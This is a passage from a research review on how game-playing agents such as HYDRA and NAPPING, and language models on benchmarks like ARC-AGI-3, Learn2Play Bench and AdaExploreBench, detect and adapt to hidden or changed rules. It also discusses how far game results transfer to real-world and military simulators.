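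In the Cart-Pole experiment, the cart suddenly became ten times as heavy. HYDRA's model starts with a cart mass of 1, which HYDRA can change in steps of 1, so the correct repair takes nine steps. The model contains 14 adjustable numbers, including the strength of gravity and the length of the pole, and up to nine steps can be combined in about 50 million ways. HYDRA assumes that the change has a single cause and considers only repairs that move one number in one direction, which leaves 252. This makes the search practical, but the search would fail if the cart became heavier and the pole longer at the same time.

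Mohan and colleagues compared HYDRA with the same planner without repair, a frozen DQN agent and a DQN agent that kept learning. Each agent played ten trials of 30 games, and the cart became heavier after the seventh game of each trial. They report that, in all three environments, model repair kept the planner effective and needed comparatively few games. Piotrowski, Stern and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Operate in Open Worlds by Adapting Planning Models*, likewise report that model repair handled one class of changes very quickly. People can also read the repairs, such as "the cart's mass is now 10".

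The comparison with the frozen planner is the fairest. The comparison with DQN favours HYDRA, because a neural network has little time to relearn in 23 changed games. More importantly, the researchers picked changes that they expected their method to handle, and the mass of the cart was already on the list of numbers HYDRA could adjust. The experiment therefore shows that HYDRA can find the right correction when it is on that list, but not what HYDRA would do about a cause that isn't.

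HYDRA can also change the order of its tasks. In one altered Angry Birds level, a wooden platform collapses as soon as the bird hits the lower pig, and the falling blocks shield the other pig. HYDRA normally shoots first at the pig it can reach with the lowest shot. After failing, it moves that pig to the end of its list of targets and tries the other first, which solves the level. It doesn't work out why the old order failed, so with many pigs it might need many attempts.

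### How well HYDRA notices changes

HYDRA detects unexpected changes differently in each game. In Cart-Pole it relies on prediction errors alone. In Minecraft it also looks for unfamiliar names in the symbolic state. In Angry Birds, a trained classifier recognises objects from their shapes and colours. It identified all 13 known types correctly and was good at flagging new ones. It did mistake a new orange bird for a red one, but the agent could still play the level.

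Another detector for Angry Birds predicts the score each shot should earn and compares it with the actual score. Mohan and colleagues trained it on about 15,000 examples from the normal game, then measured how well its prediction errors separated changed levels from normal ones. On their scale, 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Change in Angry Birds | Separation |
|---|---|
| Gravity stops affecting birds | 0.91 |
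| A butterfly heals nearby pigs | 0.87 |
| A magician turns objects into pigs | 0.86 |
| A radioactive area kills birds | 0.76 |
| Blue birds split into five | 0.55 |
| New styrofoam block | 0.54 |
| New orange bird | 0.54 |
| New object that teleports birds | 0.53 |
| A storm starts after a set time | 0.53 |

The detector was useful for four changes and close to guessing for the other five. An agent that watched only its score would miss most of the changes in the table, so HYDRA combines several detectors. In Angry Birds, it avoids false alarms by reporting a change based on scores or prediction errors only when the signal persists for more than three games. This may partly explain why it needed almost ten games on average to detect changes in the 2021 competition.

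HYDRA was also good at Angry Birds before anything changed. *Heuristic Search For Physics-Based Problems* (2023) compares three versions of it with three agents built specifically for the game, including two former champions. All the HYDRA versions did better than those agents on the simple levels, so some of HYDRA's success after a change may come from good aim rather than adaptation.

### NAPPING: overriding a trained policy

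NAPPING, the add-on whose Angry Birds results appear earlier, needs no model of the game. It works with an agent that has already learned to play by reinforcement learning, keeps the agent's policy and learns exceptions to it. *Rapid Open-World Adaptation by Adaptation Principles Learning* (Xue, Nikonova and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a driver whose brakes have weakened. The driver brakes earlier when there is a slow car ahead, but has no reason to drive differently on an empty road.

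The agent's neural network turns each situation into a list of numbers from which it chooses an action. Situations that call for the same action tend to have similar numbers, and NAPPING uses this to decide how widely an exception should apply:

1. The agent acts as it did before the change, and NAPPING scores the result of each action.
2. If a score falls below a threshold, NAPPING stores the situation and stops trusting that action. At first it assumes that the action has stopped working everywhere.
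3. When the agent next wants to take that action, NAPPING substitutes another one. It discards substitutes that fail and keeps one that works.
4. If the substitute later fails in a different situation, NAPPING stores that situation too and looks for a separate substitute there. From then on, each new situation follows the rule of the stored situation it most resembles.

In the driver's case, NAPPING might learn to replace "accelerate" with "brake" when a slow car is far ahead. If it then braked on an empty road and got a poor result, it would learn to treat the two cases separately. NAPPING can learn from a few failures because it chooses from a short list of actions instead of adjusting thousands of weights.

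Xue and colleagues tested NAPPING in Cart-Pole, Angry Birds and two other simple games. In MountainCar, a car with a weak engine can climb a hill only by rocking back and forth to build up speed. In CrossRoad, the player crosses eight lanes of traffic. Outside Angry Birds, each trial had 40 normal games and 40 changed ones, and they compared NAPPING with a frozen copy of the same agent and with two ordinary ways of continuing its training.

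| Game | What changed | Trials | Result with NAPPING |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | Gravity, pole length, push strength and both masses, each from a tenth to ten times normal | 5,000 per agent | Median score back to the maximum in under ten games with PPO; slower with DQN |
| MountainCar | Engine power and gravity | 2,000 per agent | 71% fewer failures for DQN, 59% fewer for a weak PPO agent |
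| CrossRoad | Speed, direction or order of the cars | 100 per change and agent | About half of the crossings succeeded |
| Angry Birds | Seven changes from the 2022 competition | 40 per change | Pass rate back to about 80% |

In Cart-Pole and CrossRoad, neither the frozen agents nor those that simply kept training recovered, although all had played the normal game perfectly. The Cart-Pole agents did worse even when gravity became weaker or the push stronger, which should have made the task easier. These comparisons are good evidence for NAPPING because the agents started from the same training.

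NAPPING's median result in Cart-Pole was the maximum, so at least half of the trials reached it, but the rest could have gone badly. Xue and colleagues chose the median because some combinations were very hard or impossible, and NAPPING did struggle with very short poles, very weak pushes and very strong gravity. They also drew each value evenly from its range, so about 91% of the values were above normal, and the trials provide far more evidence about increases than decreases.

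In MountainCar, NAPPING helped even a weak PPO agent that had never learned the normal game and failed it every time. The agent improved greatly in the first changed game in which NAPPING was active. Since it had no earlier success to recover, this suggests that NAPPING is partly a quick way to improve any poor policy, whether or not a change made it poor. NAPPING also improved results when the changed game was easier than the original. A method that waits for failures could miss this improvement, but the detector for MountainCar reacted to unusually good scores as well as bad ones.

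Detection is the weakest part of these tests. In the three simpler games, the researchers switched on the detector only after five changed games, so it could not raise a false alarm during the normal phase. In Angry Birds, they told the agents when the change occurred. The results therefore measure how well agents adapt when they get substantial help with timing.

### What is shared and what people write for each game

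Both methods work in more than one game, but each needs a good deal of preparation for every new one.

| | HYDRA | NAPPING |
|---|---|---|
| The same in every game | Planner, simulator and search for repairs | Method of dividing situations and trying substitutes |
| Knowledge of the normal game | Model written by hand | Network trained on that game |
| Sign that something is wrong | Error measure, thresholds and decision rule set by hand | Score for each action and thresholds set by hand |
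| What it can change | Listed numbers, in fixed steps, and the order of tasks | Choice among a fixed set of actions |

Some of this preparation is harmless, since any player has to learn the rules of a new game, and a model of normal Minecraft doesn't reveal what will change. Other parts reflect the builders' guesses about the changes. In the normal pogo-stick game, HYDRA can usually succeed by crafting and trading. Its builders also gave it tasks for exploring other rooms, opening chests and mining unfamiliar objects, which it tries when its usual tasks fail. These extra tasks are sensible, but people chose them, and they help only with changes that such exploration can solve.

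HYDRA's measure of error also reflects human judgement about what matters. In Angry Birds, it adds 50 points for each pig whose fate differs from the prediction, plus the difference between the bird's predicted and actual maximum height. The threshold is 10. A change that affected neither the pigs nor the bird's maximum height would not affect this score. In Minecraft, the measure mainly counts missing or extra objects, and the threshold is 2.

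NAPPING depends just as heavily on its scoring rule. In Angry Birds, a shot succeeds if it destroys at least one pig. The agents with NAPPING returned to their earlier level after every 2022 change except one, which added a bone that the player also had to destroy. A shot that destroyed the bone earned nothing under the old rule, so the rule didn't encourage NAPPING to repeat it. NAPPING failed in *NovPhy* for the same reason when the right first move was to waste a bird. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that the rule ignores an action's long-term value and suggest updating the rule after the change.

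Neither paper tests its method in the remaining games, but these limits suggest how the methods might transfer. HYDRA's models predict a single outcome for each action. In Minecraft, where chopping a tree yields a varying number of logs, HYDRA assumes the maximum and makes a new plan if it gets fewer. In Monopoly, almost every dice roll would contradict such a prediction, so HYDRA would need a different measure of error. NAPPING would have trouble scoring individual decisions in Monopoly, because a good purchase may not pay off for many turns. ViZDoom gives quicker feedback, but NAPPING could get the player killed by trying substitute actions one by one.

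Loyall and colleagues demonstrated their model-revising agent, Coltrane, in those two games. Between them, HYDRA and Coltrane cover all four, which is a good sign for correcting an explicit model as a general approach. But they are different programs, so their combined results don't show that one agent can adapt in all four. A stronger test would put one agent through all four games with secret changes like those in the 2021 Angry Birds competition, where HYDRA came third of six on points.

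## Language models in games whose rules are hidden

Unlike HYDRA and NAPPING, a language model can start playing without a hand-written model of the game or any practice, because its training text covers the rules of most famous games and plenty of advice on playing them. It needs only software that lets it see the game, keep notes and act. Researchers often call this test set-up a harness.

Prior knowledge of a game makes results harder to interpret. If a model plays Monopoly better in its tenth game than in its first, it may have learned from experience, or it may just have recalled more of its training text. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection to earlier tests of learning, many of which use familiar tasks. A tester's new rule may also be familiar to the model, since people have published many house rules for Monopoly. Knowing the usual rules can also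 hinder a model, as it did in the experiment with altered Minecraft recipes.

Language models can also reason about a change described to them. If a tester states that rooks now move like bishops, a model can work out some of the consequences before its next move, whereas an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent can't use the sentence. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, models recovered most of their lost performance when they were told what had changed. A test of whether models can discover a rule therefore has to withhold the description.

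A language model can adapt without retraining. Its weights stay fixed during play, but its choices depend on its context, the text available to it when it acts. A line in its notes, such as "the blue key opens the door now", can change its behaviour immediately, whereas the learning agent in NovGrid needed long retraining after the same rule change. But the model can use only what the set-up keeps in its context, so the set-up's design affects how much it can learn.

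Most tests with hidden rules measure how well a model learns an unfamiliar game, not whether it notices that a familiar game has changed. In an unfamiliar game, a player knows that the rules are unknown and has reason to experiment. After 40 games in which the yellow key opened the door, the player has little reason to try the blue one. When the yellow key fails, the player has to treat the failure as evidence against a rule that has always worked. A model that learns new games quickly could still have trouble giving up old rules.

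### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games, in March 2026. Players must work out both the rules and the goal without instructions. After each action, a model receives only a text version of the screen and the level number, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The games are deterministic, so players don't have to separate the effects of the rules from those of chance, as they do in Monopoly.

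The score measures how few actions a model needs compared with people. As The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains, the score for a level is

(human actions / model's actions)²,

with a maximum of 1. Suppose the human baseline for a level is 20 actions. A model that takes 25 scores 0.64, and one that takes 40 scores 0.25. Later levels count for more, because they require a deeper understanding of the game. Only actions that change the game count, so a model can think for as long as it likes without a penalty, but every experiment beyond the human baseline lowers its score.

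A model can therefore finish every level and still get a low score. If it used five times as many actions as the baseline on each level, it would score only 4%. People also lose points for extra actions. They solved all 135 games, but OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public ones. A player who uses about 1.4 times as many actions as the baseline on a level scores 48% on it.

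ARC Prize seems to have changed its human baseline. In March, The Decoder described the baseline as the second-best of ten first-time players. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* uses the median number of actions among people who completed the level, which is easier to match. The change matters for claims that a model has overtaken people, but it can't explain the rise in scores since March. If the median player needed one and a half times as many actions as the second-best, the change would multiply a level's score by at most 1.5², or 2.25.

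### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

At launch, the best of the leading models The Decoder lists scored 0.37%. The next table shows the scores from then to November 2026. The figures for GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol come from Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, and those for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports the standard scores of the last three models and the adapter scores of Argon and GPT-6.2 Astra. The standard set-up gives every model the same simple interface and lets it carry notes forward. An adapter instead uses the memory features that the model's provider designed for it.

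| Model | Standard set-up | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

The 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's *Results* and is probably an adapter score, since the figures there for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon match their adapter scores. Smaller models have not improved as much. On the same list, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.8% and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8%, both in October.

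With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after models could finish the games. But once a leading model works out how a game operates, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

Astra's notes give some idea of how it does this. It recorded the positions of objects, the rules and its unfinished plans in a compact notation it invented for each game. In a separate set-up where it could run code, it wrote small programs. For a maze game with guards, it began with a route finder, added rules for combat, modelled the moving patrols, and wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened. HYDRA makes similar checks, but Astra built its own model of the game during play. If a rule changed later, the same checking program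 could show that the model was wrong. ARC Prize did not test this, because players of its games have to discover hidden rules rather than adapt to changes in rules they have already learned.

### Whether the score measures the model or the software

OpenAI found the gap between the two set-ups in July, when it investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly. The official set-up deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. It kept the record of moves and some brief notes, but the model had to work out the game again each turn. It also discarded the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

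OpenAI kept the private reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize later found a large gap of the same kind with GPT-6 Astra. The public games are also a weaker test than the unpublished ones used for the headline scores. GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on the public games even with the official set-up, and ARC Prize notes that one entrant in its competition found that they didn't reliably predict leaderboard results.

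ARC Prize's results for GPT-6 Astra suggest that how a set-up handles the game's history matters most. Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and reasoning switched off, compared with 62.7% on the standard set-up with reasoning at the maximum. A model that isn't reasoning should have little private reasoning to preserve, so most of the adapter's benefit probably came from keeping a better record of the game. However, ARC Prize didn't test the adapter's features separately.

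The headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the software's role in the 99.9% score. The software is an adapter that manages memory, and it contains no solutions to the games. GPT-5.6 Sol had similar memory features when it scored 38.3% on the public games, so much of the difference between the two scores must come from the newer model. However, The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a set-up built by hand for that game, and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Its success on the known game depended on human knowledge of it.

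ARC Prize defends the standard set-up as a fair way to compare providers, and thinks a truly general AI should solve the games under those conditions. But the standard set-up doesn't measure the model alone either, because the score also depends on how well the model writes notes to use after its earlier reasoning has been discarded. The adapter score is more relevant for predicting how an agent will cope in use, because providers keep the agent's memory when they deploy it. The choice of set-up also affects which model looks best. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by about 11 points on the standard set-up but seems to trail it slightly with adapters.

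In a test of unexpected change, the set-up might delete the normal games from the model's memory before the change arrives. The model would then have nothing to compare the new games with, so it might not detect the change. But it might also adapt faster, because no record of the old rule would remain to mislead it. OpenAI's adapter preserves private reasoning that ARC Prize can't read, so it would be hard for researchers to tell whether a model had recognised a change or recovered by luck.

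### Learning twenty invented games

Li and colleagues designed 20 text games to separate learning from prior knowledge. The rules are new and often contradict common sense. In one game, a player wins promotion by stealing a colleague's lunch, and hard work achieves nothing. The player reads a description, picks actions from a list and gets a score at the end. Outcomes are deterministic. Every model plays three separate trials of each game, with five attempts per trial, or ten for the five hardest games. Those five games count for half of the overall result.

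Eleven models played through OpenCode, a general set-up for coding agents that lets a model run commands and use files. Two also played through the set-ups their own providers sell. The table shows some of the results on a normalised scale. In the hardest games, "gain" is the average score over the last three attempts minus the average over the first three. In the others, it compares the last two attempts with the first two.

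| Player | Best score | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | 27.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 in OpenCode | 74.5 | 53.8 | 21.3 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max in OpenCode | 72.5 | 51.1 | 25.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode | 34.0 | 22.3 | 9.2 |
| Best person in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 |
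| Top five people in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 | 17.1 |

These gains are good evidence of learning because they depend on memory. In a simpler set-up that erased everything between attempts, Opus 5 got slightly worse, with a gain of −5.1. With the complete record of its earlier attempts, its gain was 11.4. Knowledge the model already had can't explain the difference, because the same model was used both times.

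On the learning curves, Qwen 3.8 Max improved by an average of 6.3 points per attempt, compared with 5.2 for Opus 5.5, but Opus 5.5 had the higher average score. Opus 5.5 may have less room to improve because it does better from the start, so improvement per attempt would be a poor way to rank models on its own.

Li and colleagues conclude that the best people outperform the models, but the comparison favours people. Between 21 and 30 college students played each game, and the researchers selected those with the highest best score and compared that score with the models'. Even among 25 equally good players, the highest score would be impressive by chance. The models' scores are averages over three trials, without this selection. Even so, Opus 5 in Claude Code came within three points of the best person on best score, and its average score was nearly nine points higher.

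In games that stayed the same between attempts, people varied their actions more from one attempt to the next than models did. After a disappointing attempt, the top three people in each game set a new personal best on the next one 33% of the time, compared with 22% for the models. Models tended to stick with a strategy that partly worked. In a game about making gems, one run of Opus 5 failed several times to make a more valuable gem, concluded that it was impossible, and went back to its earlier recipes. The same habit could lower scores after a rule change, when a familiar strategy may still earn some points but no longer be the best.

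Summaries of past attempts can make the habit worse. In another run of the gem game, a method that condenses experience into instructions turned one failed combination into a rule against many others, including one that would have worked. With the model Kimi K3, keeping the full record worked at least as well as every condensing method tested. With Opus 5, two of those methods scored higher than the full record, so the best choice depends on the model. The winning paper in ARC Prize's 2026 competition also uses complete records. According to Faisal, its method lets a model use code to search the whole history of what it observed and did.

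Li and colleagues also tested transfer by changing the characters, objects or layout between attempts in half of the games while keeping the rule the same. They compared these games with versions in which nothing changed. With the changes, Claude Sonnet 5's rate of improvement fell from 4.9 points per attempt to 2.2, while Opus 5's fell only from 4.1 to 3.5. In one game, Opus 5 applied what it had learned about earlier bosses to new ones, while Sonnet 5 tested each new boss from scratch. Some agents repeated a choice by its position in a menu after the menu had changed, because they had recorded what worked without figuring out why.

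This tests generalisation, because the rule never changes. A model that works out why stealing lunch leads to promotion can use that knowledge in a new office. If the boss began firing people for stealing lunch, the model would still have to notice the change.

### When a hidden rule changes without warning

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tests this missing step, although it is not a game. The agent makes a series of decisions in a simulated setting such as a hospital, a bank or a factory. Each case consists of several measurements, and the agent picks one of four actions, ordered from mildest to strongest. A hidden rule determines the best action from only some of the measurements. The rule may add them up, require all or any of them to pass a threshold, or go through them in order of priority.

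Before each batch of cases, the agent can run probes, in which it invents a case and sees how well each of the four actions would have worked. It decides how many to run. At some point, the rule changes without an announcement. One factor stops mattering, another takes its place, and a third begins to work in the opposite direction. In a factory, for example, a high temperature that used to call for a stronger response might now call for a milder one.

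The agent keeps the results of its probes, but the researchers remove completed cases from its context and leave only the scores. A sudden drop in the scores suggests that something has changed, but doesn't show what. The researchers ask the agent to describe the rule just before the change and again at the end. They keep these questions out of its context so that the questions don't reveal the change.

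Eight models each attempted 256 of these tasks. The main measure, calibrated accuracy, gives partial credit for actions nearly as good as the best one. Choosing at random scores 0% on average, and always choosing the best action scores 100%. "Repeated probes" in the table are probes that the agent ran before the change and again afterwards. The last column shows how accurately the agent identified what had changed.

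| Model | Calibrated accuracy | Different probes | Repeated probes | Change identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.25% | 88 | 10.3 | 64% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9% | 99 | 7.0 | 48% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52.9% | 113 | 16.0 | 45% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7% | 42 | 5.5 | 26% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1% | 23 | 0.7 | 10% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 20.6% | 13 | 0.1 | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3% | 8 | 1.0 | 14% |
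| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1% | 5 | 0.2 | 6% |

The two weakest models had barely learned the original rule, so their accuracy couldn't fall much when it changed. The other six models' accuracy fell by an average of 26.9 points in the first batch after the change. It recovered only partly, and was still 7 to 19 points below its earlier level in the last two batches. Wang and colleagues didn't test Claude models or GPT-6 Astra, so the results don't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

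To find out why the models struggled, the researchers removed the rule change, which raised calibrated accuracy by 6.2 points on average. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained 14.7 points, but GPT-6 Sol gained almost nothing, even though its accuracy also dropped when the rule changed. The researchers also kept completed cases in view, which gave the models more evidence without their having to collect it. This raised accuracy by 9.4 points on average, and by more than 15 points for four models. The models were thus better at using evidence than at finding it, except for Qwen3.8-27B, which did worse with the extra evidence. It ran far fewer probes of its own, and the cases it relied on may have gone out of date when the rule changed.

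More probing did not reliably lead to better adaptation. Among the three best models, which all ran many probes, DeepSeek ran the most and had the lowest accuracy. When the researchers forced models to probe before every batch, the average number of different probes rose from 33.9 to 53.8, but calibrated accuracy fell by two points. The 33.9 matches the average for the six models other than GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, so the experiment probably left out those two, which were the best. The experiment is good evidence that weaker models choose uninformative probes, but it doesn't show whether a strong model would benefit from running more.

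Repeating an old probe directly tests whether a rule still holds, because a different result means that something has changed. Most of the models identified the change more accurately in tasks where they repeated more probes. GPT-6 Luna repeated fewer than one probe per task on average, and in about two thirds of its tasks it described the rule in exactly the same way before and after the change.

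Models were worst at detecting that a familiar factor had begun to work in reverse. In 17.7% of tasks, they identified both the factor that had dropped out and its replacement but missed the reversal. The opposite happened in only 4.1%. To recognise a reversal, a model has to identify which way the factor worked before and after the change. It also has to keep testing factors whose effects it seems to have already worked out.

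## What results in games show about robustness in the real world

An agent that can't adapt in a game is unlikely to cope with a similar change in the real world, where conditions are usually harder. The game gives the agent accurate information, introduces one change at a time and lets it lose any number of times. Success in a game is harder to interpret, because it shows only that the agent can adapt under these favourable conditions. A failure also needs checking, because the test itself may have caused it, as NovPhy's aiming tool did.

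### The case for games

Control over the game helps researchers work out why an agent fails. If its score drops after a change that makes the game harder, the agent may still be playing as well as anyone could. Blüml and colleagues ruled out this explanation by making Atari games easier. They couldn't edit the games' proprietary code, so they overwrote values in memory while the games ran. In Freeway, where a chicken must cross a road, they stopped the cars. In Kangaroo, where a mother kangaroo must reach her joey, they removed the monkeys that attack her.

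The researchers compared agents with people on 15 changes, one per game. Even IMPALA, which had avoided the collapse in Pong, lost more than half its performance in ten of the games. They had picked changes on which most agents did badly, so this figure doesn't measure how agents respond to changes in general. But people did better after most of the same changes, so added difficulty can't explain most of the failures.

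To check whether the agents had simply misread the screen, the researchers also tested agents that work with a list of objects and positions instead of raw pixels. Changes of colour barely affected these agents, but most changes to the gameplay still did, so poor perception was only part of the problem. In a car or a robot it would be much harder to separate perception errors from other causes, because nobody can replace the camera with a perfect list of the objects around it. Blüml and colleagues caution that results from such stylised games may not transfer to more realistic settings.

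Games also make it easy to keep changes secret from the agents' builders, as SAIL-ON did. Holder and colleagues argue that systems tested by their own designers often fail after deployment. Kejriwal and Thomas think that how an agent reacts to a secret change is the closest proxy for how it would react to a surprise in the open world.

Performance in these games is still only a proxy for robustness in the real world. As Holder and colleagues acknowledge, a true open-world task is one that nobody has considered yet, even in a simulation. Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, argue that machine learning largely overlooks robustness to kinds of situations that nobody has foreseen. "Knightian" refers to the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risks with known odds from uncertainty that nobody can put odds on. No library of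 50 changes can measure robustness to that kind of uncertainty. But if an agent fails on changes that people can imagine, there is little reason to trust it to handle unforeseen ones.

### Conditions that make games easier

In most of these games the agent receives exact information. Doctor and colleagues describe a planning system for underwater vehicles that depended on such information. In work published in 2014, Wilson, McMahon and Aha moved it from a simulator to the sea. In the simulator, every sensor reading corresponded to one state of the world, so a new reading always meant something relevant had changed. At sea, noise could produce many different readings in effectively the same situation.

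An agent designed for the simulator would keep finding differences between its sensor readings and its model of the world. Each difference could trigger a new plan, so the agent might replan endlessly without carrying out any plan. The vehicle could then freeze, drift off course or lose contact with its users. According to Doctor and colleagues, it could not complete any nontrivial task until the developers changed its software to simplify the sensor data with bounding boxes. In effect, the boxes treated a range of readings as the same state. The existing planner then worked in open water.

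The sea had not changed, so these were false alarms, and the developers, not the agent, solved the problem. Several of the SAIL-ON agents detect changes in much the same way, by comparing their predictions with what they observe. In Monopoly, an agent can be certain that a rule has changed if a fine is a dollar too low, but an agent with noisy sensors has to tolerate some error. For example, if it measures the range of enemy missiles with a typical error (standard deviation) of one kilometre and ignores differences of up to two, about 5% of its readings will still look like changes, and it will usually miss a real increase of one kilometre.

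A SAIL-ON trial also contains only one change, which lasts until the end. Real changes can overlap, and opponents can respond to how the agent adapts. Chadwick and colleagues give the example of NATO's air campaign against Serbia in 1999. Serbian troops were more steadfast and better equipped than NATO had expected. Their missiles and guns forced aircraft to fly higher, which made targets hard to find, and the troops unexpectedly used missiles with controlled radar emissions. An agent that assumes a single cause, as HYDRA did in Cart-Pole, could easily settle on the wrong explanation in such a campaign.

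The most ambitious kind of adaptation is to improve with each surprise, and testing for it requires repeated changes. Kejriwal and colleagues, who distinguish weak, semi-strong and strong forms of open-world learning, call for systems that improve in this way and describe them as "antifragile". The standard SAIL-ON trial can't measure this improvement, because testers reset the agent before it faces another change. They could instead let one copy of the agent keep its memory through ten different changes and reset another copy before each one. If the first copy recovered faster from the tenth change, it would have learned something about adapting in general.

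The agent's goal usually stays fixed as well. Chadwick and colleagues let the enemy's goals change but not the tested agent's, because they think changing the agent's goals would defeat the purpose of the experiment. A fixed goal keeps scores from before and after a change comparable. Outside a test, people change their minds about what they want, and they don't mention some of their wishes until an agent violates them.

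Losing a game matters little because another game follows. Three early losses barely lower an agent's pass rate over a long trial, but in SAIL-ON's fighter jet scenario they could mean three lost aircraft. An agent that never detects the change would do even worse. In Chadwick and colleagues' example, such an agent keeps sending aircraft towards missiles whose range has increased.

In a game, the agent also finds out quickly how well it is doing. Holder and colleagues conclude from SAIL-ON that this makes interactive tasks fundamentally different from tasks such as recognising images, where the agent needs someone to supply the correct label. An agent that sorts medical images could misclassify a new disease for a long time without any sign that it was making mistakes.

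Testers could remove these advantages one at a time, for example by adding noise to the symbolic state or delaying the score, to find out which ones an agent depends on. Such tests would still be games, but they would show how quickly an agent's performance declines as conditions become more realistic.

### HYDRA in military simulators

There is little direct evidence that agents that adapt well in games also do so in the real world, and the closest evidence comes from other simulators. By the time SAIL-ON finished in 2023, every agent had to handle all eight levels of the novelty hierarchy in three domains and in a separate military one, according to Holder and colleagues. A contract summary on Inknowvation includes an option for OpenMIND's developers to apply their agent to a realistic defence task and compare it with less adaptive systems, but neither source reports results.

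*Novelty Accommodating Multi-Agent Planning in High Fidelity Simulated Open World* (Chao, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2024) tested HYDRA, the planner that repairs its own model, on a mission in which military aircraft must destroy a ground target while avoiding missiles. The tests used a medium-fidelity simulator and a high-fidelity one with more noise, randomness and hidden information. Each campaign had 20 battles, and a change appeared at a randomly chosen battle.

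The table shows how often HYDRA destroyed the target and how often its aircraft survived after each change the researchers tested in both simulators. A protected site is a place the aircraft must not hit, such as a town or an embassy. When one is close to the target, the right decision is to abort the mission.

| Change | Medium fidelity: target destroyed | Medium fidelity: aircraft survived | High fidelity: target destroyed | High fidelity: aircraft survived |
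|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected site near the target | 5% | 100% | 5% | 100% |
| Longer missile range | 100% | 50% | 9% | 64% |
| Target harder to destroy | 100% | 100% | 64% | 93% |
| Severe weather | 85% | 100% | 71% | 100% |

In the high-fidelity simulator, a control agent that couldn't detect changes or repair its model never destroyed the target after a change. HYDRA's results with the tougher target and the bad weather are therefore good signs that model repair can work outside simple games. But HYDRA's success with the longer missile range almost disappeared in the more realistic simulator.

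The evidence is also limited, because the high-fidelity percentages appear to come from a single campaign of 20 battles for each change. With the longer missile range, for example, the percentages match HYDRA destroying the target in all nine normal battles but only one of the 11 changed ones. That drop is too large to be due to chance, but the smaller differences in the table could be.

HYDRA had trouble even before that change. It missed the target in 22% of the normal battles, while the control agent destroyed the target in all of them. HYDRA also raised false alarms in 22%. Both figures would be two battles out of nine, perhaps the same two. Chao and colleagues explain that they hadn't finished adapting HYDRA's model to the ordinary randomness of the high-fidelity simulator. If HYDRA was mistaking chance events for changes, it had a problem similar to the underwater vehicle's.

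Moving HYDRA to the military simulators also took a lot of human work. Several aircraft act at once and in continuous time, so the predicted and observed states no longer line up step by step, and the developers had HYDRA compare only the final states. For the weather, they gave it a memory of the explanations it had already tried. They also chose by hand which parts of the model it could alter, including the range of enemy missiles, the toughness of enemy targets, and the locations of bad weather and protected sites. These choices closely match the changes in the table.

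The experiment shows that people can rebuild a design from games for a more realistic setting, but finding out whether an agent's score in a game predicts its score elsewhere would require testing several agents in both. CIMARRON beat HYDRA at Angry Birds, for example, but these results don't show whether it would have done better than HYDRA with the aircraft. Even a test of all six agents from the 2021 competition would need to be interpreted cautiously, since the same agent would come first in both settings one time in six by chance alone.

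Engineers also test adaptation on real machines, but with systems that did not come from the research on games. In another DARPA programme, Aurora Flight Sciences demonstrated FALCON on uncrewed boats. FALCON is a control system that adjusts a vehicle's steering and other controls as conditions change, and the company reports that it made the boats safer in challenging conditions. The demonstration does not show whether game scores predict the results of such tests.

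For language models, *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) recommends giving agents a few long tasks in real settings and studying their behavior in detail. The paper presents these evaluations as a complement to benchmarks, and they would also complement games well because they include the noise and vague goals that games leave out. However, researchers can't tell from a handful of unrepeated tasks how often an agent fails or which change caused the failure. They could run the same agents in both games and real settings to check whether weaknesses found in the games reappear.

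### What a success score leaves out

HYDRA destroyed the target in every medium-fidelity battle after the missile range increased, but it lost an aircraft in about half of them. Its repaired route sometimes passed within range of the missiles, and the aircraft dodged them only half the time. HYDRA couldn't correct this because its model predicts a single outcome, in which every aircraft survives. The scoring system that Chadwick and colleagues designed for such missions has no category for destroying the target but losing an aircraft.

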